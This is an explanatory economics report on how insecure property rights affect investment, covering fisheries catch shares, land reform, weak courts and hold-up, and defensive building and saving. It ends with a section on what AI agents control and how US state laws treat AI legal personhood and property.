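The owner of a fishing boat faces a more certain loss than a forest owner does, because another boat will probably catch any fish left in the water. Suppose 50 owners with equal boats share a fishery. If one leaves 100 kilograms of fish to grow and breed, and this adds 150 kilograms to later catches, that owner will get back about 3 kilograms, and so does better to catch the fish now. Under a limit on the total catch, each owner will still hurry to catch as much as possible before the fleet reaches the limit, and the owners will press the government to raise it.

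Catch shares give each fisher, community or cooperative a fixed percentage of the total catch that scientists recommend. In the most common form, holders can sell their shares. According to *Can Catch Shares Save Fisheries*, an article in the magazine Resources, the rights are long-lasting, and because they are percentages, the total can rise and fall with fish stocks. A boat with a 2% share gains nothing by racing other boats to the fish. If all the boats accept a lower limit this year, that boat gives up 2% of the extra fish left in the water and can expect 2% of the larger catch later.

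Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compared 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares by the end. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below 10% of its highest recorded level. By 2003 about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed, but those with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others. Before the reforms, the two groups had followed similar paths toward collapse.

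Governments may have introduced catch shares where the fish were already in better condition, and many of the reforms were in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. The researchers therefore also compared fisheries in the same ecosystems or with similar species, and each fishery with itself over time. In the matched comparisons, the share of collapsed fisheries rose by about 0.54 percentage points a year without catch shares, and each year under catch shares offset between 0.37 and 0.54 points of this. If every fishery had switched in 1970 and gained as much, about 9% would have been in collapse in 2003. This projection is the least reliable part of the study because it extends results from about 1% of fisheries to all the rest.

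The study also can't separate the effect of a secure share from the effect of the limit on total catch that comes with it. Some of the other fisheries probably had no effective limit, and a limit alone might have protected their fish. A small catch doesn't always mean that there are few fish, since a fleet may have stopped fishing for other reasons. Costello and colleagues would have preferred to measure fish populations, but no worldwide records existed. In a 2010 review, *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, Costello, Lynham and colleagues kept the main conclusion but acknowledged that later studies had both supported and challenged it.

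### Does land reform save forests?

Bohn and Deacon's forest results suggest that more secure ownership should slow deforestation. Reforms of land rights test this more directly. An August 2025 meta-analysis of the stronger studies of land reform in developing countries found no statistically significant average effect on deforestation, people's livelihoods or the carbon stored in the land. Reforms that clarified the rights of communities or Indigenous peoples, and schemes that involved local people in managing the forest, appeared to work better than titles imposed from above with no other support. There were few studies of each outcome, so these differences are tentative, and the averages could hide a real benefit in some places.

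The tree example assumes that the owner chooses between cutting now and cutting later, but she may also be able to replace the forest with something more profitable. A farmer who becomes surer of keeping her land has less reason to strip it for quick cash, but more reason to clear it for oil palm or cashew, which take years to pay off. These opposing effects help to explain why the average might be close to zero. The process of reform can also prompt clearing, as it did among the villagers in Somalia's Jubba valley who expected outsiders to register their land. Communal rights may protect forests better because the communities that hold them often depend on the forest for firewood, food or grazing, and so lose more when it goes.

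## Do weak courts and unenforceable contracts cut long-lived investment?

The forest owners near the woodpeckers feared losing the use of their trees. A business can also lose much of the income from an asset it keeps, if a customer refuses to pay the agreed price and no court will enforce the contract. Economists call this hold-up, and the risk of it can stop an investment that would have made both sides better off.

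### A machine for one customer

Suppose a car maker wants a hinge that fits only its own cars. A supplier would have to spend 60 on special equipment to make a batch of hinges worth 100 to the car maker. They agree on a price of 80, so each expects to gain 20. Once the equipment is in place, the car maker reopens the deal. The supplier can't recover her 60, and nobody else wants the hinges, so the two are now bargaining over the full 100. If they split it evenly, she gets 50 and loses 10. A supplier who foresees this won't buy the equipment.

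The car maker loses too, since it never gets its 20. It would gladly promise to keep to the price, but once the equipment exists it saves 30 by breaking the promise. It could offer the supplier 10 in advance to bring her total to 60, but she could then keep the money and not buy the equipment, so that deal would also need enforcing.

The supplier is safer if she has another possible customer. If a second manufacturer would pay 30 for the hinges, she can get 30 without the car maker, so the two of them bargain only over the remaining 70. She gets 30 plus half of 70, or 65, which makes the investment worthwhile. With an outside offer of v, she gets 50 + v/2, so she invests whenever v is at least 20. An AI agent that built its tools around a single online platform would have no outside offer.

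A court can protect her as well, but only if it works quickly. If she is certain to win the agreed 80 after n years, without interest, her claim is worth

80 / (1 + r)ⁿ

today, and she will settle for anything above that. At a discount rate of 10%, a three-year wait leaves her with about 60, just enough to cover the equipment. A five-year wait leaves her with just under 50, so the threat of suing is worth nothing to her, even though the judges are honest and always reach the right verdict.

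In a hold-up, unlike a seizure, the supplier keeps her equipment, but the car maker takes part of the income from it. A government does the same when it raises a mine's taxes after the company has dug the mine. The loss works like a one-off tax on the payoff, so it doesn't compound the way the yearly risk of seizure does.

Long-lived equipment is also vulnerable because the supplier pays for all of it at the start. Suppose she could make the hinges with ten tools that cost 6 each, and each tool wore out after making a tenth of the batch. If the car maker held her up over the first tenth, she would get 5, lose 1 and stop. The car maker would lose the other nine-tenths of its hinges, so it has a reason not to hold her up. Imperial Oil used the same tactic against a government when it built its Cold Lake project in stages. A supplier can't spread out her spending this way if she has to buy one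 machine that lasts ten years.

### Profits that owners kept out of their firms

In *Property Rights and Finance*, Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff (2002) asked whether owners invest less because they fear losing the returns or because they can't borrow. In 1997 they surveyed about 1,400 manufacturers with between seven and 270 employees in Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Russia and Ukraine. Owners reported roughly what share of the previous year's profits they had put back into the firm. They also said whether firms in their industry paid bribes for government services or licences, whether those firms paid for "protection", and whether the courts could enforce a contract with a customer or supplier. Asking about the industry let owners describe their own experience without admitting to anything.

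The table shows predicted reinvestment, based on the researchers' estimates, for firms that started from scratch, after controlling for industry, country, firm age and the owner's background.

| Problems reported, out of four | Predicted share of profits reinvested |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 55% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 34% |

Access to loans did not explain the gap. Banks in these countries almost never lent without collateral, but in each country more than three-quarters of the owners who answered the question had some to offer. Owners with collateral reinvested no more than owners without it. In Russia and Ukraine, owners took profits worth about 12% of sales out of their firms, money they could have reinvested. Bank loans came to 2.3% of sales in Russia and 0.8% in Ukraine. But these firms were unusually profitable because few competitors had yet entered their markets, and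 access to loans might matter more where profits are thin.

Bribery had a clearer effect than bad courts. When Johnson and colleagues separated the two, owners who reported more bribery and protection payments still reinvested less, but among the new firms the link between distrust of the courts and reinvestment was too weak to distinguish from zero. That link was stronger in Russia and Ukraine, where nearly every owner reported bribes, so bribery could not explain why some invested more than others. But that comparison included only 116 firms, because many owners there did not answer the questions about bribery.

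Pessimism could produce the same pattern, since a gloomy owner may both complain about officials and invest less. Johnson and colleagues accept that this may inflate their estimates. On the other hand, they surveyed only surviving firms, which leaves out people whom extortion had driven out of business or kept from starting one. Among firms that had split off from state enterprises, neither bribery nor distrust of the courts made a clear difference. The survey also didn't record what owners bought, so we can't tell whether they cut back more on machines than on raw materials.

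### Courts and governments measured separately

A country with bad courts often has a predatory government too, so it is hard to tell which deters investors. Acemoglu and Johnson (2005), in *Unbundling Institutions*, tried to separate the two effects across former European colonies. To measure protection against the state and powerful elites, they mainly used a rating of the legal limits on a country's rulers. To measure contract enforcement, they counted the formal steps needed to collect on a bounced cheque or an unpaid commercial debt. According to World Bank figures they cite, enforcing a simple debt contract took 495 days and cost more than four times the average yearly income in the Dominican Republic, compared with 50 days and less than 12% of the average yearly income in New Zealand.

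Rich countries can afford better courts and government, so Acemoglu and Johnson needed features of colonial history that affected only one of these. British colonies inherited a legal system that requires fewer steps to collect a debt than the one that France and most other European powers imposed. The difference in legal systems had little effect on how far the law limits rulers today. Those limits are weaker where many European settlers died, as Acemoglu and Johnson had argued with James Robinson in 2001, and where the local population was dense in 1500. Neither factor affected the number of steps needed to collect a debt.

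Considered alone, weaker contract enforcement goes with lower investment. Across all the countries with data, one extra point on the index of legal formality, roughly one standard deviation, went with an investment share about 1.9 percentage points lower. But when Acemoglu and Johnson included both contract enforcement and protection against the state, and used colonial history to predict them, only protection against the state seemed to matter for investment, income and private credit. Weak contract enforcement seemed to affect only the size of the stock market. Braunfels (2016), in *Further Unbundling Institutions*, also studied former colonies and found no evidence that better contract enforcement raises income. He found that limits on political elites had a strong effect on income, and some evidence that property protection did too.

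Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is that people can adapt to bad courts but not to a bad government. A lender who can't rely on the courts can charge higher interest or lend only to people she knows. But no contract can protect her from the state, because the state decides whether to enforce contracts.

Adapting raises the cost of borrowing, though, and that hurts slow projects more. If a lender wants to earn 5% and expects to lose a tenth of her loans each year, she must charge 16.7%, even to a borrower who always repays. At that rate, the ten-year project in the first example was not worth doing, but the one-year project was. Acemoglu and Johnson measured total investment as a share of national output, so they would not have detected a country moving from slow projects to quick ones.

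Colonial history may also have affected today's economies in other ways, as critics of the 2001 study argued. English law, for example, might have helped economies through channels other than contract enforcement. Acemoglu and Johnson found no sign of this once they allowed for protection against the state. If English law did help in this way, their estimates would exaggerate the benefits of contract enforcement, which makes their finding of no effect harder to dismiss.

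### Flour mills and aircraft

Weak courts might change what a country invests in without changing how much. To test this, Nunn (2007), in *Relationship-Specificity, Incomplete Contracts, and the Pattern of Trade*, measured which industries are most exposed to hold-up. If an input is sold on an organized exchange, or trade publications list a price for it, its suppliers probably have other buyers. Nunn treated all other inputs as specialized and calculated their share of each industry's inputs by value.

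| Industry | Specialized share of inputs |
| --- | --- |
| Flour milling | 2% |
| Petroleum refining | 4% |
| Primary aluminium | 6% |
| Aircraft | 89% |
| Computers | 96% |
| Cars and light trucks | 98% |

Nunn then compared the 1997 exports of 146 countries in 222 industries. Countries with above-average ratings for their courts made 63% of their exports in the industries that use more specialized inputs, and the other countries made 40%. The difference remained when he controlled for each country's skilled labour and capital, and for the tendency of rich countries to specialize in certain industries. The courts' estimated effect on the pattern of trade was larger than the effects of skill and capital combined. He estimated that if Thailand's courts had been as good as Taiwan's, its computer exports would have been about $7 billion a year instead of $2.8 billion.

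The courts still explain only about 2.3% of the variation in world trade that remains after allowing for some countries and industries exporting more overall. Nunn's main rating also covers crime and general respect for the law, so it may reflect protection against the state as well. But he found the same pattern using World Bank data on how difficult it is to collect a debt.

A country that exports aircraft may also build better courts because its manufacturers need them. Nunn tried to rule this out by using the origin of each country's legal system, as Acemoglu and Johnson did, but the estimated effect grew when it should have shrunk. He concluded that legal origin probably affects trade in other ways too. He then paired countries that have British legal systems with countries that have French ones, and the British-law countries exported relatively more in industries with specialized inputs.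 The difference fell by more than half, but did not disappear, when he paired countries with similar incomes.

These results do not conflict with those of Acemoglu and Johnson. Nunn's method sets aside differences in countries' total exports, so it can't show whether weak courts reduce total investment. It suggests that weak courts steer investment away from assets that suit only one partner. Many long-lived assets are not of that kind, and in Nunn's data the industries that use the most specialized inputs tend to need less capital than other industries. An oil refinery lasts for decades, but the goods it buys and sells have many buyers, so its owner probably has more to fear from the government than from a customer who breaks a contract.

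### More judges in India

Other researchers have studied changes within a single country. In 2019, India's district courts had more than 11 million cases pending for over three years, and about a quarter of their judges' posts were vacant. *Frontline Courts As State Capacity* (Rao, 2022) studies the effects of changes in the number of judges at these courts. A district judge usually stays two or three years before moving to another district under rules based mainly on seniority. Because recruitment is slow, a court may gain or lose a judge for reasons that have little to do with the local economy.

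Rao analysed six million case records from 195 courts between 2010 and 2018 and matched them with the accounts of companies registered in the same districts. With an extra judge, a court resolved about 200 more cases a year. In the following years, banks lent more to local industry and firms paid less interest. The average firm's wage bill rose by 5% and its profit by 40%. Firms not involved in any lawsuit also gained. Rao estimated that the extra tax revenue alone was at least three times the cost of the judges.

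Profits can change by a large percentage when they are a small part of a firm's income, so the 40% change is less surprising than it looks. Senior judges choose their next posts before junior ones do and may prefer districts that are doing well, but Rao found no sign that firms were already growing faster before a judge arrived.

The firms gained mainly through credit. Many cases in these courts are about unpaid debts, and in *Improving frontline courts in India spurred local economic development*, a later summary, Rao emphasizes the courts' role in helping banks recover loans. Banks can then lend that money again. Cheaper credit and growth in firms' working capital, which pays for things such as wages and stock, explain over 80% of the rise in profit. The study is therefore good evidence that faster courts help firms, but it offers little evidence on whether firms build more long-lived assets.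 The backlog has continued to grow, reaching about 50 million pending cases at the end of 2024, nearly 20% more than in 2020, according to Common Cause's *The State of the Judiciary*.

### What can replace a court?

Extra judges made a difference, which suggests that businesses can't easily manage without courts. But most firms in countries with weak courts still trade, and they have several ways to make a deal safer.

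One way to manage without enforceable contracts is to keep dealing with the same partner. If the car maker orders a new hinge every year, each needing new equipment, it gains 20 on each order by paying the agreed price. It can save 30 once by reopening the deal, but the supplier will then never work for it again. At a discount rate of 10%, the future orders are worth 200, so it pays the agreed price. If it orders a new hinge only once every six years, the future orders are worth about 26, so it reopens the deal. Repeated dealing therefore works worst for equipment that a customer rarely needs. If the supplier accepted a price of 70 instead of 80, the car maker would keep to the deal even if it ordered only every nine years, but her profit would halve.

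Nunn cites research finding that the long-standing ties within Japanese car makers' *keiretsu* (groups of firms) encouraged suppliers to invest in specialized equipment and made Japanese parts more competitive with American ones. But Japan also has dependable courts, so this is weak evidence that such relationships can replace them. Johnson and colleagues had reliable figures on credit from suppliers for four of their five countries. What firms owed their suppliers came to about 3% of sales in Poland and Slovakia, but only 0.7% in Ukraine and 0.1% in Russia, the two where owners trusted the courts least. Relying on old partners also means passing over new ones who might do the work better or more cheaply.

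The car maker could instead make the hinges itself, which economists call vertical integration. Klein (2008), in *Asset Specificity and International Trade*, notes that firms with specialized assets tend to use contracts or integration instead of one-off purchases. Nobody can hold up the workshop, because the car maker owns it. But the car maker has to pay for a workshop and specialists for each kind of part it makes, even if it needs only a few. If this raises the cost of a batch above 100, the hinges are no longer worth making.

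Nunn tested how well integration replaces courts. He reasoned that integration is harder for industries that use many different inputs, and found that courts affected exports nearly twice as much in those industries as in the rest. Integration therefore seems to help, but courts still mattered in the industries where it should be easiest. The number of inputs is a rough measure of how hard integration is, since products with many inputs are also more complicated in other ways.

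Lenders in countries such as Malawi, Moldova and Mozambique write contracts that let them take collateral without going through the slow standard court procedure. This works well for a truck, which the lender can sell, but badly for the hinge equipment, which nobody else wants. The assets most exposed to hold-up are therefore also the hardest to borrow against.

People also do business with relatives and neighbours, who can't easily cheat them and then avoid them. This limits their choice of partners to people they know, who may expect something in return, as the relatives of Ghana's rubber growers perhaps did. Close ties can also put off outsiders, as they did slightly in the land-buying experiment in Cotonou.

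## When does insecurity make people build or save more?

Suppliers who can't rely on a court can change whom they deal with, and owners can sometimes reduce the risk itself by making their property harder to take. The simple formula treats the risk of loss as fixed, so it can be wrong about how such owners behave. Some insecure owners plant more trees than secure ones, and some spend heavily on defence. Others save a larger share of their wealth because they expect to lose part of it.

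### Planting a claim

Across much of Africa, people traditionally gained rights over land by visibly working on it, and kept those rights by continuing to use it. Sjaastad and Bromley (1996), in *Indigenous Land Rights in Sub-Saharan Africa*, explain that these rights covered what people's labour produced more than the land itself, so a villager might sell a hut or a standing crop but not the field. When land becomes scarce and neighbours dispute it, a tree, a house or an irrigation furrow is strong evidence that the holder means to stay. A farmer who loses the dispute may still receive compensation for what she planted or built.

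Sjaastad and Bromley worked out how much this could matter. If r is the discount rate and p the yearly loss risk, a field that yields a every year is worth

a × (1 − p) / (r + p)

to its holder. An improvement can raise a, lower p, or do both. The table applies their model to a field that yields 100 a year, held by a farmer who discounts at 20%.

| Situation | Yearly loss risk before | Yearly loss risk after | Value of the improvement to the farmer |
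| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure owner, yield rises by 20 | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Yield rises by 20, risk unchanged | 5% | 5% | 76 |
| The same, with full compensation after eviction | 5% | 5% | 96 |
| Yield rises by 20, risk falls slightly | 5% | 4% | 100 |
| Yield rises by 20, risk falls a lot | 5% | 1% | 186 |
| Yield unchanged, risk falls slightly | 5% | 4% | 20 |

The risk of eviction cuts the value of the improvement from 100 to 76, but a fall of one percentage point in that risk makes up the difference, because a safer claim protects the field's existing yield of 100 as well as the extra 20. If the improvement doubled the yield, the risk would have to fall by almost three points, since more of the farmer's gain would then come from the improvement.

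In the last row, the farmer would pay up to 20 for a shed that adds nothing to the harvest, while a secure owner would pay nothing. Building to strengthen a claim can therefore be wasteful. Sjaastad and Bromley think such building may still do some good in places where farmers otherwise invest too little.

Farmers in western Ghana have a strong reason to build claims in this way. Among the Akan, the largest group there, a man's land traditionally passes to his brother or his sister's son, and his wife and children may get nothing. He can give them land while he is alive if his extended family agrees, which it often does once cocoa is growing on the land. He seals the gift by offering ritual drinks to the elders, and because they witness it, the gift is hard to contest later.

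For *Women's Land Rights in the Transition to Individualized Ownership*, Quisumbing, Payongayong and colleagues (1999) asked groups in 60 villages which of six rights, including planting trees, renting out and selling, a farmer could exercise without permission from relatives or the chief. In the most heavily Akan villages, farmers had on average about one of the six rights on inherited family land, fewer than one on land the family had allocated to them temporarily, and about five on land they had received as a gift after someone planted trees there. The researchers then studied 391 parcels with mature cocoa, comparing those held by the same household.

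Temporarily allocated land was the least secure, yet the share planted with cocoa was about 20 percentage points higher there than on inherited family land. Yields there were lower, by 105 to 147 kilograms per hectare depending on the method. Quisumbing and colleagues suggest that farmers were planting to win the right to transfer the land. That would explain the low yields, because a farmer who mainly wants a claim needs trees in the ground but has less reason to plant them densely or look after them. Women who headed households seemed to need more trees to win a gift of land. Cocoa covered 40% to 50% of their land when they received it, compared with 20% to 25% for men.

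The evidence has some weaknesses. The comparison leaves out parcels without mature cocoa, including any unplanted family land. In simple averages, Akan men had cocoa on 43% of their allocated family land, compared with 53% of gifted land and 64% of land cleared from forest. Privately bought land, which farmers held securely, also had more cocoa than inherited land, so security seems to encourage planting too. But a parcel stops counting as family land once the family approves a gift, so the figures for family land leave out farmers whose planting led to a gift.

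### Trees, terraces and houses

An owner who builds to strengthen a claim should choose things that other people can see. In *Tenure Security and Land-Related Investment*, Deininger, Jin and colleagues tested this in Ethiopia, where local authorities had repeatedly redistributed farmland. They compared tree planting with terracing, which means cutting steps into a slope to hold soil and water. Terraces do more for the harvest, but neighbours notice them less. In a national survey, farmers who had experienced a redistribution planted more trees and built fewer terraces.

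Insecurity had therefore shifted farmers' effort towards trees, the less productive investment. Deininger and colleagues estimated that removing the risk of another redistribution, and settling disputes with local authorities, would make farmers 28% more likely to invest in terraces but only 4% more likely to plant trees. They estimated that the additional terraces alone would raise farm income by 1.5%, so the full gain could be larger. The survey data can't rule out that places with past redistributions differed in other ways, such as having flatter land, which needs fewer terraces.

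Evidence from Burkina Faso is harder to interpret. Platteau and colleagues found no effect of security on investment there once they allowed for the effect of investment on security. Deininger and colleagues cite the study as evidence that farmers invest mainly to make their land more secure. But Platteau and colleagues stressed that traditional village rules already give farmers the basic rights they need for small investments. If so, the farmers may have had little insecurity to respond to, and the result is weak evidence about larger investments such as irrigation works or plantations.

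In *Land tenure security and investment*, Bambio and Bouayad Agha later studied rural Burkina Faso using data that followed farms over time. They found that farmers with stronger rights invested more in improvements attached to the land, and that those improvements strengthened their rights.

Between 1996 and 2003, Peru's government gave titles to more than 1.2 million households that had settled on public land in cities. Field (2005), in *Property Rights and Investment in Urban Slums*, pointed out that families without titles may build to protect their claims, because governments may be less willing to evict a settlement that has solid houses and streets, and community leaders may reallocate plots to families who build on them. Titles could therefore reduce building by removing these reasons for it. Field compared ten kinds of home renovation before and after the programme, and found that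 the rate of renovation rose by more than two-thirds. In Peru, insecurity seems to have discouraged families from building, for fear of losing what they built, more than it encouraged them to build to protect their claims.

### Guarding and fighting

Owners can also protect property by watching over it or fighting for it. From the late 1980s, the economists Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas, and Herschel Grossman with Minseong Kim studied this with contest models, in which people divide their resources between producing things and fighting over them.

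In a simple version, two rivals each hold resources R. Each decides how much to spend on fighting, f₁ and f₂, and uses the rest for production. They then fight over everything they have both produced, and each wins a share equal to their share of the total fighting effort. The first rival therefore gets

f₁ / (f₁ + f₂) × (2R − f₁ − f₂).

One more unit of fighting wins her a larger share of the output but leaves one unit less to share. She does best when the two effects balance:

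(2R − f₁ − f₂) × f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)² = f₁ / (f₁ + f₂).

The rivals are identical, so both spend the same amount f, and the condition becomes (2R − 2f) / 4f = 1/2. This gives f = R/2, so each rival spends half of what they have on fighting.

If each rival starts with 100 and spends 50 on fighting, they produce 100 between them and take 50 each. If neither fought, each would have 100. But either would lose by cutting back alone. If one cut her fighting from 50 to 30 while the other stayed at 50, total output would rise to 120, but her share would fall to three-eighths and she would get 45.

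Contests like this also discourage building. Even if the rivals start with different amounts, as long as neither has more than three times as much as the other, each still spends a quarter of their combined resources on fighting and ends up with a quarter. For example, a rival with 120 and a rival with 80 both finish with 50. Hirshleifer called this tendency for the poorer side to gain ground the paradox of power. Someone who adds 30 to her own resources before the contest therefore ends up with only 7.5 more. If the 30 came from an investment of 10, she would have done better to spend the 10 on herself, even though the investment tripled her money.

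The figure of a half depends on how decisive an advantage in fighting is, which Hirshleifer's models represent with a number, m. In the example, each rival spends a share m / (1 + m) of their resources on fighting, which is a half at m = 1, as above, and a third at m = 1/2. The example also assumes that all output can be fought over and that the same weapons serve for attack and defence. Grossman and Kim modelled attack and defence separately. In their model, if defence is effective enough, nobody attacks and owners keep what they produce, although they still have to spend resources on defence. Barbed wire on the American Plains was a cheap defence of this kind, and farmers there invested more once they had it.

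Peru's land titling programme provides evidence on how many hours of work people lose to guarding their property. *Entitled to Work* (Field 2007) compares regions the programme reached early with regions it reached later, and households with weak rights with those that already had ownership rights and so gained less from a title. This tests whether work patterns changed most among households with weak rights in regions the programme had already reached. A general improvement in the local job market should have affected households with weak and strong rights alike.

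Titles led people to work substantially more hours and to shift from working at home to working outside it. Field argues that families without titles had kept someone at home to protect the house. Adults also took over work from children. In the 2002 version of *Entitled to Work*, Field estimated that a title made child labour 28% less likely. Adults make better guards, so before the programme some families may have sent children out to work while an adult stayed home. The data only cover where and how long people worked, so the guarding is an inference, though it is hard to see why else a title would lead people to work outside the home.

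Guarding a farm is different because a farmer can watch over her field while she weeds it. In *The impact of land titling on labor allocation*, Nakasone studied land titles in rural Peru and described two opposing effects. A title frees people from guarding their land, so they can work elsewhere, but it also makes improving the land more worthwhile, which draws them back. By comparing titled households with similar untitled ones, Nakasone estimated that the second effect was much larger. Women in Benin seemed to move their labour to fields outside the village that surveyors had not marked. They may have been guarding these fields while farming them.

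The walls, locks and watchtowers a household uses to guard its property cost money now and last for years, so an observer who counted only construction could mistake them for productive investment.

### Saving to offset losses

The third way insecurity can make people save more involves no claims or fighting. It applies to a holder who lives off her wealth, spending part of it each year and saving the rest. Each unit she saves becomes R units a year later, after any losses. She values next year's wellbeing at a fraction b of this year's. The curvature of her utility function, s, measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to her as she spends more. If her spending halves, an extra unit becomes worth 2ˢ times as much to her, which is four times as much when s is 2 but only about 1.4 times as much when s is 0.5.

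She saves the right amount when moving one unit from this year to next would not make her better off. This happens when her spending grows each year by a factor of (bR)^(1/s). If she saves a constant share of her wealth, her wealth grows each year by that share times R, and her spending grows at the same rate. Setting the two growth factors equal and dividing by R gives

saved share = (b × R^(1−s))^(1/s).

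Suppose b is 0.9 and her savings earn 5%, so R is 1.05. Then a local strongman begins taking 10% of her savings every year, which lowers R to 0.945. The table shows the share of her wealth that she saves. In the last column, instead of the levy, she faces a 10% chance each year of losing everything and falling back on a fixed income, such as help from relatives.

| Curvature, s | No losses | A certain 10% levy each year | A 10% chance each year of losing everything |
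| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 85% | 77% | 69% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 93% | 98% | 88% |

The levy affects her in two ways. Less of each unit she saves survives, which encourages her to spend now. But she will also be poorer next year, so whatever survives will matter more to her, which encourages her to save. At s = 1 the two effects cancel exactly, because 10% less survives and each remaining unit is worth 11% more to her (1 divided by 0.9). Below 1 the first effect is stronger and she saves less, and above 1 the second is stronger and she saves more.

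The second effect is easier to see in an extreme case, where she must have 50 next year to feed her family. She has to set aside 47.6 without the levy and 52.9 with it. The larger the losses, the more she must save, even though saving earns her less.

With s at 2, she saves a larger share every year under the levy but still ends up with less. After ten years she has about 45% of her original wealth, compared with about 75% if there were no losses. Her extra saving offsets only part of the loss, so a country of people like her would still become poorer than one without the strongman.

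In the last column, her saved share falls at every level of curvature, even though the average loss is the same 10%. After a total loss she gets the fallback income however much she saved, so extra saving helps her only in the years when she keeps it. The risk therefore acts like impatience, exactly as in the simple formula, and lowers b from 0.9 to 0.81. Under the levy, by contrast, some of her savings always survive to help her in a bad year. A farmer with ten scattered plots who expects to lose about one a year is closer to the levy case, while a farmer who could lose her only plot is closer to the last column.

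Studies of land rights can't show which row of this model describes real farmers, because they have mostly recorded what people put into their land rather than their total saving. The formula also gives the holder only one way to save. If she could buy jewellery that the strongman never finds, she might save just as much and still neglect her fields.

### Which effect should win?

The first question is whether building lowers the risk of loss. In western Ghana, planting cocoa strengthens a farmer's claim, and farmers plant even where their rights are weakest. In Akwapim, leaving a field unplanted weakens the claim, and insecure farmers rest their land for less time than the soil needs. A pine stand allowed to grow old may attract protected woodpeckers and logging restrictions, so threatened owners cut early. A mine built all at once gives the state more to seize, so threatened owners build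 in stages. When building lowers the risk, the size of the reduction matters. In the example above, a one-point fall in risk was enough for a modest improvement, but an improvement that doubled the harvest needed a fall of almost three points.

If building does not change the risk of loss, the effect of insecurity depends largely on whether the holder can hide or move the asset. Sjaastad and Bromley note that an evicted farmer keeps her oxen and tractor but leaves her trees and furrows behind. Someone who fears eviction should therefore put her money into animals and tools, and her land will suffer even if her total wealth does not. But thieves can take oxen, so the right choice depends on who is likely to take her property.

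Needing a minimum to live on mainly affects how much a holder saves, and only when she has something to spare. A family already living on the minimum cannot cut its spending to make up for losses, but a slightly richer family that fears falling below it may save more as losses grow. The richer family would still have little reason to put the extra savings into a field it could lose all at once, unless planting there made the field harder to take.

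## How secure is what AI agents hold today?

Suppose a woman gives an AI agent access to her account at an online shop, a budget of $500 and a list of things to buy. The agent can spend the money, but the money and the account are hers. The developer of the agent's underlying model can change or withdraw it, and the shop can lock the agent out. If the developer replaces the model next month, its successor (a later model or copy that takes over an agent's role or resources) may have access to the same account and list, and whatever is left of the $500.

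An agent's holdings are the resources it controls, such as money, accounts, computing time, data, tools and copies of itself, whether or not it legally owns them. A farmer who decides what to plant usually also bears the loss if someone takes the field. If someone takes an AI agent's holdings, the developer, the user, the agent and its successor may each lose something different, or nothing.

It is unclear what counts as one agent. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson's essay on agents that nobody can trace to a responsible person or firm, describes an agent as a simple program that keeps calling a language model. The same program can call several models, and one model can serve many programs, each with its own memory and instructions. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines with any model they like. A user who switches models can keep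 the agent's files and accounts, so the new model has everything the old one had. Whether the agent has lost anything depends on whether "agent" means the program or the model.

### Property that cannot own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems in the United States are the property of the companies that create them, and that those companies' leaders decide what happens to the systems. They add that a contract between a person and an AI system is at best unenforceable. Property rights, as defined at the start of this report, are enforceable abilities, so an AI agent has none, however much money it can move.

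Several American states have also passed laws on whether an AI system can be a legal person, meaning something that can have rights and duties, as a company can.

| State | What the law or bill does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | Bars personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state code, with no ban | Law since 2023 |
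| Utah | Bars government bodies from granting or recognizing personhood for AI | Law since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the word "person" in the state code | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would have barred personhood for AI | Passed the House, then apparently lapsed |
| Ohio | Would bar AI from personhood, from owning or controlling property, and from company office | In a House committee in April 2026 |

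The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) came first. Utah's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a section of the state code, bars legal personhood for AI, as well as for bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. North Dakota's legislators considered a similar ban but removed it before passing their bill, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a study of the Idaho and Utah laws. The table's wording for Tennessee follows FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, and the law firm Orrick dates the law from April 23, 2026.

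Oklahoma's bill had passed the House and a Senate committee by April 20, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after April 21. The bill probably failed, since its sponsor told HPPR in June that he would look for ways to bring back some of his AI proposals (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

None of the four enacted laws directly addresses what an AI system may own. Whether they rule out ownership depends on what personhood means, and Liebman describes two theories. On the dominant one, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties. Letting an AI system own a bank account would then make it a person, which Idaho and Utah forbid. The rival theory treats personhood as a cluster of rights and duties, so a single right might not be enough. The question has little effect on agents today,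 since they could not own anything before these laws either. The laws mainly make it harder for a court or agency to allow ownership later.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is more direct. As introduced, it would stop AI systems from "owning, controlling, or holding title to" any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. It would assign whatever an AI system produces or manages to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Those may be three different people, and the bill does not rank them. If a developer and a user both claimed money an agent had earned, the bill would rule out the agent as owner but would not settle which of them owned the money. The Ohio House's page on *House Bill 469* showed it still in committee in April 2026.

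Some politicians elsewhere have instead considered giving AI systems legal status or ownership rights. Pearson notes that the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017, and that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed in 2026 to let AI agents own and manage companies. These ideas are separate from proposals to give AI agents rights to make them safer.

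### Control without ownership

An agent can still control a good deal of money. In the simplest case, someone gives it the password to an account or a card with a spending limit. The account holder remains the owner and can withdraw permission.

A crypto wallet gives the agent more independence. Whoever has the wallet's private key, a long secret number, can move the money without a bank approving the transfer or checking their identity. An agent with the key has sole control of the money as long as the key stays secret. But anyone who controls the computer the agent runs on may be able to copy the key and take the money, and the agent cannot sue to get it back.

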